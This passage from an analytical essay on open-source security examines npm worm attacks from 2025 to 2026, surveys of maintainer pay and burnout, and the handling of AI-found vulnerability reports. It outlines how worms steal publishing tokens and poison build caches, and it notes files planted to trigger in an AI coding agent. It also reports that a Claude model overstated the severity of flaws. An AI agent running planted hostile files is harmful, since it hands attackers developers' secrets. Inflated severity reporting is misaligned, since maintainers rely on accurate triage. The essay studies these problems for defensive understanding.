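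In these cases, the damage also did not depend on how long the flaw stayed hidden. Log4Shell went unreported for eight years, with no sign of attacks until the last days of that period, whereas CrowdStrike's error did enormous harm in 78 minutes. A long-hidden flaw is worrying mainly because attackers may find it before defenders do.

### What famous cases can show

The failures in the table are well known because they got past the first defenses and then affected many people. Nobody writes a case history when a company's own reviewer catches a dangerous mistake before release, or when a volunteer maintainer rejects a bad patch in a few minutes. We therefore can't conclude from the table that outsiders usually find flaws before insiders do.

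Case histories include only the backdoors that someone discovered. If each planted backdoor has a probability p of ever being discovered, there are on average (1 − p)/p hidden backdoors for every known one. That ratio is one if p is one half and nine if p is a tenth. A single case like xz is not enough to estimate p. But anyone who attributes Freund's discovery mainly to luck should think that p is low, and so should expect more undiscovered backdoors. The same reasoning applies to SolarWinds and closed software.

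Open and closed failures also aren't equally likely to become known. Cox could reconstruct the pressure on Collin because the messages were on a public mailing list. The history of Microsoft's key became public largely because the victims included senior officials and a government board kept asking questions. After Heartbleed, OpenForum Europe asked what flaws remained hidden in proprietary code. Comparing the number of famous open and closed failures can therefore mislead for the same reason as comparing CVE counts.

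Famous failures alone also can't give us a failure rate, because we need to know the total number of projects. Three disasters among thousands of widely used open-source projects would be a far lower rate than three among ten. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose comparable open and closed products first and then count the failures in each, including the minor ones.

A single case can still disprove a claim about what always happens. Heartbleed shows that public code used by thousands of companies can go without adequate review, and the Exchange Online breach shows that a rich company with full control can neglect basic maintenance.

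## Attacks on package registries

Case histories cover one failure at a time, while package registries provide a series of similar attacks on the same kind of system. For npm, anyone can download a dated record of every release. Registries also test the idea that a system with thousands of independent authors has no center. Nobody controls who writes packages for npm, but a single company, GitHub, runs the registry. GitHub is a Microsoft subsidiary and also hosts the source code of many open-source projects.

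### A few accounts reach most of npm

Anyone can open an npm account and publish a package without review. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much influence this gives individual accounts. Its data ended in April 2018, when npm had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers (accounts with the right to publish).

A package's reach is all the other packages that depend on it, directly or through other packages. If package A needs B and B needs C, then C's reach includes both A and B. A maintainer's reach is the combined reach of every package their account can publish.

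The average package directly declared 2.8 dependencies, but those had dependencies too, so installing the average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. If each maintainer's account had the 1 percent yearly risk used earlier to illustrate weak links, attackers would have a 32 percent chance of taking over at least one of the 39 accounts within a year.

Reach was very unequal among npm packages and maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected more than 134,000 others. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018. Zimmermann and colleagues picked the maintainer with the greatest reach, then repeatedly added the one who most increased the group's combined reach. Twenty maintainers were enough to reach more than half of all packages. This method does not always find the smallest possible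 group, so fewer might have been enough.

In March 2016 the owner of left-pad, a tiny utility, removed it from npm and accidentally made a large share of all packages impossible to install, because they depended on it.

Concentration also lets defenders focus on protecting a small number of accounts. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the number of unvetted maintainers an average package depends on.

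Reach is a maximum, however, because many projects fix the exact versions of their dependencies and pick up a new release only when somebody updates the list of versions. Teams also share some accounts, so 20 accounts may belong to more than 20 people.

These figures are now eight years old, and the newest large survey of dependencies does not replace them. Bly (2024) announced this survey, Census III, in *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study*. The Linux Foundation produced it with Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science, using more than 12 million observations of open-source libraries at 10,000 organizations, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Insights into Open Source Software Usage and Security*. These observations are better evidence of what organizations use than the links between published packages. But the census set out to find the most popular libraries,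 which does not show who can publish them. Wheeler (2024) also warned in *Now available* that the census undercounts system packages, because its data come from tools that look inside applications. It would therefore tend to miss packages like xz.

### How stolen publishing rights spread a worm

Developers often let programs publish packages for them. To do this they create a token, a string of characters that works like a password. A worm can use these tokens to move from one maintainer to the next:

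1. Somebody installs an infected package, and npm runs a script that came with it.
2. The script searches the computer for tokens and other secrets.
3. If it finds an npm token, it looks up every package that the token's owner can publish.
4. It adds itself to those packages and publishes them as new versions, which other people then install.

Microsoft notes that one stolen token can therefore produce malicious releases of every package its owner can publish. Whether the worm keeps growing depends on how many further accounts each stolen account leads to:

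new accounts per stolen account = installs per hour × hours before removal × share of installs that yield a usable token

As a hypothetical example, suppose each stolen account's packages get 1,000 installs an hour, and one install in 1,000 yields another account's token. If the infected versions stay available for two hours, each stolen account leads to two more on average, and the worm grows. If the registry removes them after 24 minutes, each leads to an average of only 0.4, and the worm dies out. The combination of popular packages and slow removal is therefore especially dangerous.

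Most installs of a malicious package give the attacker nothing useful. The worm ChainDrop, for example, could spread through an install only with a token that could publish without a second login check, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*.

### September 2025 to July 2026

The recent series of attacks began with a phishing email rather than a worm. On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained chalk, debug and other small JavaScript packages, received an email that appeared to come from npm's support staff and warned of outdated login settings. Junon followed the link, as Cybersecurity Help's *Massive NPM supply chain attack impacts packages with over 2.6B weekly downloads* recounts. Deceiving this one maintainer let the attackers put code for stealing cryptocurrency into 18 packages with more than 2.6 billion weekly downloads. BeyondMachines' *Major NPM supply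 chain attack compromises 18 popular packages, injects cryptocurrency-stealing malware* reports that the compromised versions were available for about two and a half hours and that npm had to step in.

A week later, attackers released a worm called Shai-Hulud. The security firm Aikido found that it used stolen tokens to update each victim's other packages and posted the victim's secrets in public GitHub repositories. The attackers also helped it spread. Socket's *Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* identified seven versions of the worm, and because it could not edit its own code, the attackers must have prepared and released the new versions themselves.

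GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 versions, so GitHub was probably counting versions.

A second wave on 24 November hit packages from companies such as Zapier, PostHog and Postman. CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* reported 492 affected packages. npm was due to cancel an older type of token on 9 December, and Eriksen's *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* suggested that the attackers wanted one more attack before the deadline.

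The Mini Shai-Hulud attacks began on 29 April 2026 with four packages for developers who use SAP's business software. The next wave, on 11 May, is the most instructive because the attackers did not need to steal a password or token to start it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed how they got into TanStack, a popular group of JavaScript libraries.

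The attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code, which anyone can do. An automated check ran the proposed code, which planted files in a store that the project reuses between builds. Eight hours later, a maintainer made an ordinary change that started the release process. That process loaded the planted files, and the attackers' program took a temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory. TanStack's own tests had failed, so the normal publishing step never ran, but the program still published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages within six minutes.

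The attackers benefited from two properties that advocates of openness value. TanStack accepted proposals from strangers, and its public files let the attackers calculate in advance where the release process would look for stored files. But TanStack could have accepted proposals safely by keeping unreviewed code away from anything the release process used. An automated build system can also publish, so counting only the people who can publish understates the number of weak links.

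By the end of that day the worm had infected 169 npm packages and some on PyPI. The infected packages included 57 from the automation company UiPath and the official JavaScript client of Mistral AI, a French company. Programmers use the client to call Mistral's AI models from their own software, so the immediate danger was to the programmers' computers and passwords.

On 12 May somebody published the worm's source code on GitHub. The copies there were removed, but by then other attackers could already reuse the code. Unit 42 warns that similarities in the code no longer show who is responsible for an attack.

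Attackers took over one maintainer's account on 19 May and published 639 infected versions in about an hour, mostly of data-visualization packages from Alibaba's @antv collection. Shah, in *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again*, counted more than 2,700 GitHub repositories that the attackers had created with stolen tokens. On 1 June they used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish infected packages without code review, even though Red Hat has paid staff and a security team. In July attackers exploited a flaw like TanStack's in AsyncAPI, which the November wave had already hit. Microsoft (2026) found that the malicious code in AsyncAPI's packages ran when a program loaded them, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

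| Date | First target | How the attackers got in | Packages infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | chalk, debug and others | Deceptive email to one maintainer | 18 |
| Mid-September 2025 | Several maintainers (Shai-Hulud) | Stolen credentials | 195 |
| 24 November 2025 | Several projects | Stolen credentials | 492 |
| 29 April 2026 | SAP | Stolen credentials and a loose publishing rule | 4 |
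| 11 May 2026 | TanStack | Flaw in the build process | 169, plus some on PyPI |
| 19 May 2026 | @antv | One npm account | 323 |
| 1 June 2026 | Red Hat | One employee's GitHub account | At least 32 |
| July 2026 | AsyncAPI | Flaw in the build process | 5 versions |
| 4 August 2026 | keyv (ChainDrop) | One maintainer's GitHub account | About 450 |

### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026, attackers used the GitHub account of maintainer Jared Wray to add a worm to keyv, a library that stores data as pairs of names and values, and to ten related packages. They published the infected versions through Wray's own automated release process, so the packages carried valid signed records of where they had been built. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) and *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reconstruct the day almost minute by minute.

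| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Attackers create the first malicious change to keyv |
| 09:08 | A comment from Wray's account warns against publishing |
| 09:35 | The release process publishes the infected keyv 6.0.0 |
| 09:38 | An infected package appears under an unrelated maintainer |
| 10:17 | First public alarm, on a related project's GitHub page |
| 10:39 | npm begins removing infected versions |
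| About 11:15 | npm makes an older, clean version of keyv the default |
| 13:20 | Likhith's company, StepSecurity, has recorded 444 infected packages |
| 18:10 | Wray's 11 packages are clean, but at least two from companies are still infected |

A comment at 09:08, 27 minutes before the release, asked people not to publish until someone had investigated. The warning was visible, but the release went ahead because no one else had to approve it.

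In most of the later infections, reading the project's source code would not have revealed the attack. Microsoft found that many malicious versions had no matching change in the public repository, because the worm had altered the published package directly. npm does not require a package to match its repository. The xz attackers had exploited a similar gap.

Published totals for ChainDrop range from "over 400" packages to 868, and from over 1,300 malicious versions to over 2,200. The figure of "over 400" comes from early reports by Microsoft and Elastic, when researchers were still counting. Three of the counts agree closely. Likhith had counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions by 18:10 on the day of the attack. Smith, in *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages*, cites another firm's count of 444 packages and 2,234 versions. The security company Integrity360 later reported 452 packages and 2,251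 versions.

OODA Loop's *Massive ChainDrop npm supply-chain attack infects hundreds of packages* quotes Aikido as finding 868 packages across 1,381 versions. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives 434 packages, exactly half as many, for the same 1,381 versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* also cites Aikido for "more than 430". The 868 figure is therefore probably a double count, though none of these reports confirms it.

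OODA Loop also mentions more than 1,300 infected packages, apparently confusing packages with versions. Two days after the attack, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly described the 1,300 as versions, but other firms had already found over 2,200. Aikido's total was probably an earlier count. The best figures are about 450 packages and 2,250 versions.

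Even an accurate package count is a poor measure of how many people the worm stole from, because a single stolen token can add one package to the total or dozens, depending on how many its owner has. Three groups of company packages accounted for 293 of the 433 packages that the worm infected after Wray's.

### Downloads and infections

News reports on ChainDrop often cited how many times the affected packages were downloaded, up to two billion times a month in total. These figures count the packages' normal downloads, including clean versions, and don't measure how many computers the worm infected.

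Adding the figures together also counts many installations more than once. For example, Penligent's *Keyv npm Supply Chain Attack* notes that ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, needs file-entry-cache, which needs flat-cache, which needs keyv. Installing ESLint can therefore add one download to each of the three packages, which probably explains why their weekly totals are so similar, at 148, 150 and 154 million.

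The infected version of keyv was the default for about 100 minutes. If downloads of keyv were spread evenly over the week, about 1.5 million would have occurred in that period. Many of those were probably of older versions, because keyv 6.0.0 was a new major version and projects that specified version 5 would not normally receive it. An infected copy also did nothing at installation unless npm ran its script, and GitHub had announced in June that npm 12 would block such scripts by default.

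There is much less direct evidence of infection. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, across five accounts, that matched its method of posting stolen data. Ten is a minimum, because a security company mainly sees its own customers' systems. The number of infected computers could be far higher, but download totals cannot show by how much.

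### Who found the attacks and who stopped them

Several security companies noticed ChainDrop within minutes, because anyone can download and scan new npm releases. Likhith reports that StepSecurity's system began flagging infected versions at 09:40, five minutes after the first keyv release. Elastic received an automatic alert at "5:39 AM EST", which is literally 10:39 UTC but probably meant 09:39 UTC, since New York was on summer time.

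The firms disagree about who deserves the credit. The Next Web's *Upwind first to report malicious Keyv release* credits Upwind with the first report, while the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, credits Socket with the main analysis. Competition between security firms helps explain why the volunteer's dilemma did not delay discovery. A firm that finds an attack first gains publicity and perhaps customers, so it has a reason to act even if others probably will. That incentive may be weaker for obscure packages, where a discovery attracts less attention.

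None of these companies could delete anything from npm. The registry began removing infected versions at 10:39, about an hour after the first automatic alerts. Snyk (2026) found that eight of Wray's 11 infected releases were still the default versions at 11:16. Removing the packages after the attack was detected therefore took much longer than detecting it. By the formula for the worm's growth, faster removal would have reduced its spread even without earlier detection.

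ChainDrop is good evidence that openness helps people detect attacks and central control helps contain them. Outsiders could inspect every release without permission, and one operator could then withdraw the infected versions for all new users. Withdrawing them did not clean computers that had already run the worm or delete the copies that companies keep on their own servers. The worm also planted files in victims' repositories that could restart it when somebody opened the project in a code editor or the AI coding agent Claude Code.

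npm has dispersed authorship, but its releases reach users with few independent checks on the way. After a month the xz backdoor was still mostly in test versions of Linux distributions, whereas a new npm release can reach a user's computer within minutes. The speed of detection reflects this difference too. ChainDrop changed hundreds of packages in an afternoon, which made it easy to spot, whereas the xz attackers changed one package and tried to stay hidden.

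### What registry data miss

Counts of infected packages include only attacks that someone detected in a package. In June 2026 a campaign called Megalodon infected more than 5,500 GitHub repositories, according to CPO Magazine, but a count of infected npm packages would omit most of them. The counts also omit what attackers later do with stolen passwords and cloud credentials. A company might be breached months later and never trace the breach to an infected package.

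The record also cannot show that open registries are more dangerous than closed development. Companies keep private registries and build systems with their own tokens, and an attack on one may never become public. The record includes infected packages from ServiceTitan, Qlik and other companies only because those companies had published them on npm, where outsiders could see them. Likhith and other outside researchers could not have counted the infected packages if the same worm had spread through a company's private packages.

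## Surveys of maintainers

Registry records show which accounts attackers took over, but researchers have to ask maintainers how much time they had for security and whether they were close to giving up. Most of the organizations that have asked have a stake in the answers.

### Pay and quitting

The most quoted surveys come from Tidelift, a company that charged businesses for information about the open-source packages they relied on and paid some of those packages' maintainers. More than 400 maintainers answered its third survey, in mid-2024. Grams's *Who's paying the maintainers* reports that about 30 percent of them were Tidelift's partners. The 2023 survey had over 300 respondents, according to Security Magazine.

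The table draws on Tidelift (2024), Grams and two other accounts of the surveys. The 2021 figure for quitting comes from Ramaswami's *Open source maintainers* (2023), and the 2023 figure comes from Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*. Sonar has since bought Tidelift.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe themselves as unpaid hobbyists | Not asked | 60% | 60% |
| Say they do not get paid to maintain projects | 46% | 46% | 47% |
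| Have quit a project or considered it | 59% | 58% | 60% |

The widely repeated claim that 60 percent of maintainers are unpaid depends on the wording. Grams suggests that people who receive trivial amounts still call themselves hobbyists. In 2024, 16 percent of all respondents were hobbyists who did not want to be paid, so more money would not reach everyone.

Respondents said they spent 11 percent of their time on security in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2021. The share who had quit or considered quitting hardly changed over the same period, which is some evidence against the idea that security demands are driving more maintainers to quit. But people who have left open source altogether are unlikely to fill in a survey for maintainers.

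Most of the 60 percent had not quit. heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that 22 percent of maintainers had quit and 38 percent were considering it. Burnout was the third most common reason in the 2023 survey. Among those who had quit or considered it, 44 percent mentioned burnout, compared with 54 percent who mentioned other priorities and 51 percent who had lost interest. That 44 percent is about a quarter of all respondents, but the blog post *Open Source Maintainer Burnout* quotes it without saying whom it covers.

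### Paid and unpaid maintainers

Tidelift's main finding in 2024 was that paid maintainers were on average 55 percent more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. This is a relative difference, and the absolute differences range from 8 to 26 percentage points.

| Practice | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | 76% | 68% |
| Static analysis (software that searches code for typical mistakes) | 75% | 59% |
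| Providing fixes and advice for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% |
| A plan for disclosing vulnerabilities | 66% | 43% |
| Managing passwords and other secrets safely | 58% | 39% |
| Builds that others can repeat and check | 58% | 50% |
| Review by more than one person | 53% | 27% |
| Signed releases with a record of their origin | 50% | 28% |

Pay may not be the cause of the gap Tidelift found. Companies are more likely to pay for a package they depend on, and such a package probably already has more developers and more reason to adopt formal procedures. Suppose that pay has no effect, and that 80 percent of large projects use static analysis, compared with 50 percent of small ones. If 80 percent of paid maintainers and 30 percent of unpaid ones work on large projects, then 74 percent of paid maintainers and 59 percent of unpaid ones will report using it, which is almost exactly the gap in Tidelift's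 survey.

Tidelift's own data suggest that project size explains much of the widest gap, which is in review by more than one person. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 61 percent of unpaid maintainers work alone, against 26 percent of paid ones. Maintainers who work alone can hardly organize review by several people. If none of them do, then 27 of every 39 unpaid maintainers who have colleagues (69 percent) use the practice, compared with 53 of every 74 paid ones (72 percent), and the gap almost disappears. Payment may still have helped some projects attract a second maintainer, and Grams accepts that the survey cannot separate cause from effect.

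Tidelift's business also complicates the comparison. Nineteen percent of respondents received income from the company, while 36 percent described themselves as professional or semi-professional maintainers, so Tidelift's partners could make up about half of the paid group. Tidelift paid its partners to follow and document secure practices. Part of the gap may therefore come from the terms of their contracts, which would make it an effect of conditional funding rather than of funding alone. Tidelift also had a commercial interest in showing that paying maintainers works.

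All these figures are self-reported, and they measure practices rather than outcomes. For example, a maintainer can have a disclosure plan and still take a year to fix a flaw.

Two-thirds of respondents to Tidelift's survey said the xz backdoor had made them trust changes from outsiders less, but only 37 percent said it had made them trust their co-maintainers less. The xz attacker, however, had become a co-maintainer before inserting the backdoor. One respondent wanted to vet newcomers more strictly but said "I cannot afford to be pushing people away."

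### The Linux Foundation's surveys

The Linux Foundation asked fewer people more detailed questions. In March 2022 it recruited respondents through its members, partner communities, social media and a commercial survey panel. *Maintainer Perspectives on Open Source Software Security* (Hendrick and Ramaswami, 2023) reports that 1,175 people started the survey. Of these, 159 were maintainers or core contributors, and only 72 of those agreed to answer questions about how their main project handled security.

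Among those who gave a definite answer, 53 percent said their project fixed all vulnerabilities within 60 days of a report. Only 46 percent said developers used multi-factor login to change the code, 36 percent said the project required two people to review a change, and 20 percent said it signed its releases. About two-thirds thought the project could keep releasing new versions if its lead maintainer stepped down.

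Even if the 72 respondents were a random sample, the 53 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. More than half of the eligible people declined this part of the survey, and those with poor security practices may have been the most likely to do so. The real figures for open-source projects in general are therefore probably lower.

An older survey, the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, suggests that money and rest would not be enough to make maintainers do more security work. According to Ramaswami's summary, about half of the respondents received some payment for their contributions, yet respondents generally spent very little time on security and had little interest in it. Ramaswami recommends funding necessary work that contributors find dull, including security audits. In the volunteer's dilemma, that would reduce the burden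 of acting for whoever takes on the job.

The newest survey asked 234 contributors and maintainers about AI. Red Hat funded it (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI*). Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a maintainer's decision) were "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-written work. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of large projects now worry more about burnout than about the quality of AI-assisted code. On smaller projects, code quality is still the main worry.

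A large project may not have enough reviewers to share the load, because anyone can submit a change but only the maintainers can accept it. As the number of contributors grows, each maintainer can have more to read. Maintainers of large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Raymond's account of Linux omits this drawback of having many contributors.

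Respondents guessed the survey's percentages from memory. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) instead studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted these pull requests and typically closed them within three days. This confirms that the extra work is real, but the count includes only pull requests that maintainers labeled. They often gave no reason for the label, and one of the reasons they did give was simply that the change looked AI-generated.

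### Handling vulnerability reports

Jessy Ayala, Yu-Jye Tung and Joshua Garcia surveyed 80 maintainers of projects listed in GitHub's vulnerability database and interviewed 22. Their study, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, deals most directly with how maintainers respond to reported flaws. The maintainers' biggest difficulties were distrust of the software supply chain and a lack of automation for managing vulnerabilities.

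Many maintainers left GitHub's security features switched off because they did not know about them or thought they did not need them. One such feature lets people report a flaw privately. Some maintainers still took reports in public, where attackers can read them before a fix exists, and some ignored reports altogether. All of these maintainers' projects already had at least one published vulnerability, so neglect may be even more common among projects without one.

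These findings suggest a cause other than burnout, which is lack of awareness. A maintainer who has never heard of private reporting will not turn it on, even if well rested and well paid. Turning it on by default might help more than money would, and would require no work from the maintainer.

### Burnout

Miranda Heath, a psychologist and doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, studied why maintainers burn out. The software company Sentry funded the work through its Open Source Pledge, a campaign to get companies to pay maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, Heath interviewed seven developers, reviewed academic research and analyzed 57 texts from the open-source community. Seven interviews can show how burnout happens but are too few to estimate how common it is. People are also more likely to write publicly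 about a bad experience in open source than an uneventful one.

In *Burnout in Open Source*, Heath identifies two main pressures. Many developers do several hours of unpaid maintenance after a full day's paid work, and some users are insulting or demanding. Conscientious developers find it hard to refuse requests, which makes both pressures worse. Heath thinks better pay would help but warns that it could backfire if funders start dictating the work, since losing autonomy also raises the risk of burnout. Having several independent funders might reduce that risk, and this argument for dispersed funding does not depend on more people reading the code.

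Heath also writes that when maintainers are exhausted, "exploits get missed and malicious collaborators go undetected". This is plausible, and the exhausted maintainer of xz did hand control to an attacker. But Heath's post does not measure how often this happens.

### Ingress NGINX

The retirement of Ingress NGINX shows that a widely used component can stop receiving security patches even without an attack. Ingress NGINX directs incoming web traffic to the right program in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers. It is therefore often exposed to the internet, where a flaw is especially dangerous.

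The developers of Ingress NGINX, a Kubernetes component, stopped providing security patches after March 2026. *Open Source Maintainer Burnout* attributes this to burnout. The Kubernetes announcement in November 2025 described a shortage of people. For years only one or two people had developed the component, in their spare time, and announcing a plan to replace it had brought in hardly any help. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. A break might help a tired maintainer, but if nobody wants to work on a component, it needs a paid maintainer or a replacement.

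Many companies pay developers to work on Kubernetes, but that money evidently does not reach every component. Existing copies of the retired component keep running and become riskier whenever somebody discovers a new flaw. Users can move to another product or pay someone else to patch the public code.

The case shows that a lack of maintainers can end security support for important software. It is weaker evidence about burnout, and the loss of patches does not show that anyone was breached.

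### From burnout to insecurity

The claim that burnout makes software insecure combines several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Step | Evidence so far | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Overwork and poor rewards cause burnout | Research on other occupations; Heath's interviews | Follow the same maintainers for several years |
| Burnout makes maintainers quit or do less | Survey answers about their reasons | Compare their activity before and after burnout |
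| Nobody replaces them | 61% of unpaid maintainers work alone; Ingress NGINX | Count how many abandoned projects find a new maintainer |
| Flaws stay unfixed for longer | Ingress NGINX's patches stopped; about 1,500 unanswered issues at OpenSSL before Heartbleed | Compare repair times before and after a maintainer leaves |
| Attackers exploit those flaws | Attacks on known flaws can begin within a day | Trace breaches to projects that had lost their maintainers |

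Surveys provide the most data on quitting, enough for a rough estimate of how many maintainers the argument covers. If burnout is as common a reason among people who have quit as among those who have only considered it, about 10 percent of Tidelift's respondents have quit a project at least partly because of burnout. About 47 percent of respondents, paid and unpaid combined, work alone. If they are as likely as others to quit from burnout, roughly 5 percent of respondents have left a project with no other maintainer at least partly for that reason.

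The true share could be higher, since working alone is a strain. Someone else will have taken over some of those projects, and others will have been finished or had few users. But 5 percent would be worrying if it included even a few of the packages that much of npm depends on.

Researchers could test without another survey whether repairs slow down after a maintainer quits. Version histories show when a maintainer stops making changes, and vulnerability records often show when a fix appeared. Researchers could use these records to compare projects that lost a maintainer with similar projects that did not. It would be harder to learn whether the maintainer quit because of burnout, since the version history looks the same when someone stops because they had a baby or changed jobs.

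## Who fixes the bugs that AI finds

In 2026, AI companies began sending thousands of vulnerability reports to open-source maintainers. The results give a rough idea of who fixes flaws once finding them becomes easy.

The largest effort is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April. Anthropic gave a group of mostly large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessors. The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that finding vulnerabilities had become much easier and that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them.

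### Anthropic's open-source reports

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models find in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November, covering the previous twelve months:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
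| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported. They had replied to 71 percent of the reports, so they know about most of the unpatched flaws.

The findings did not all go through the same stages. Almost two-thirds of the reports skipped outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. These unreviewed reports may include false alarms. About 4,100 findings that the firms had confirmed had not been sent to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some were duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. Some of the delay in fixing bugs therefore occurs before maintainers hear about them.

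Patching has improved since spring. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports and counted 88 published advisories, the notices that usually accompany a fix. By November, it had sent 5,087 reports and counted 733 advisories, an increase from about 6 advisories per hundred reports to 14.

Many of the reports are recent, but the 1,596 from before 22 May were all more than five months old by November, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes details. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those older reports, 967 would still have been unfixed, apart from any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only cover patched flaws.

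The number of patches is also an undercount, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning the code. But Anthropic would have to be missing three patches for every one it counts for maintainers to have fixed half of the reported flaws.

From late August to 2 November, the number of patches rose from 421 to 629, or about three a day. At that rate, it would take four years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

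The queue of unreported candidates is growing too. It held about 21,400 in June, when Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to report them all. By November it held almost 33,000.

### VulnCheck's objections

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has been checking Anthropic's figures against its public ledger. The ledger lists an encrypted fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later, so that outsiders can verify them. After the August update, he raised several objections in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

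The best-supported claim is that Claude exaggerates severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic's own figures from May also support this. Its reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62 percent. This matters for the patch rate because a volunteer may reasonably leave a minor flaw for later.

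Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90 percent of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. But the same page shows that the "true positive" rate, 94 percent in November, is generous, because it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely ever to fix.

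The records were also inconsistent. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202, and two of Anthropic's lists gave different numbers of CVEs. Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly, which was partly justified. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated its other findings. But even if half of the 5,087 remaining reports were worthless, the 629 patches would cover only about a quarter of the rest.

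Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Long queues cause this waste because other people with similar tools find the same bugs in the meantime.

### curl

The most detailed account from a maintainer comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl. Curl is a program and library for transferring data, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Stenberg has worked on it full-time since 2019, and companies that buy support contracts help pay for the work.

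*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos scan that the curl project received on 6 May, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behavior that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug. Garrity cites this result as a reason to doubt Anthropic's success rate, but five findings are too few to support that doubt. Curl is also an unusual project, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there in under a year, so the flaws that were easy to find were gone.

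Volume was a bigger problem than accuracy. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reported in late May that security reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. They were much better than the worthless AI-written reports of earlier years, which had led curl to stop paying rewards. A maintainer can reject a bad report quickly, but for a good one Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, draft an advisory and confer with the finder and the team. This work took up almost all of Stenberg's working days, and the list of reports to handle kept growing.

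In July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month and came back rested. But *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 22 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the October release, including the first of high severity since 2023. From 26 October the maintainers asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw.

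On 5 November Anthropic's automatic scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent it 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were real bugs with no security importance.
- Three were not bugs.
- One had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

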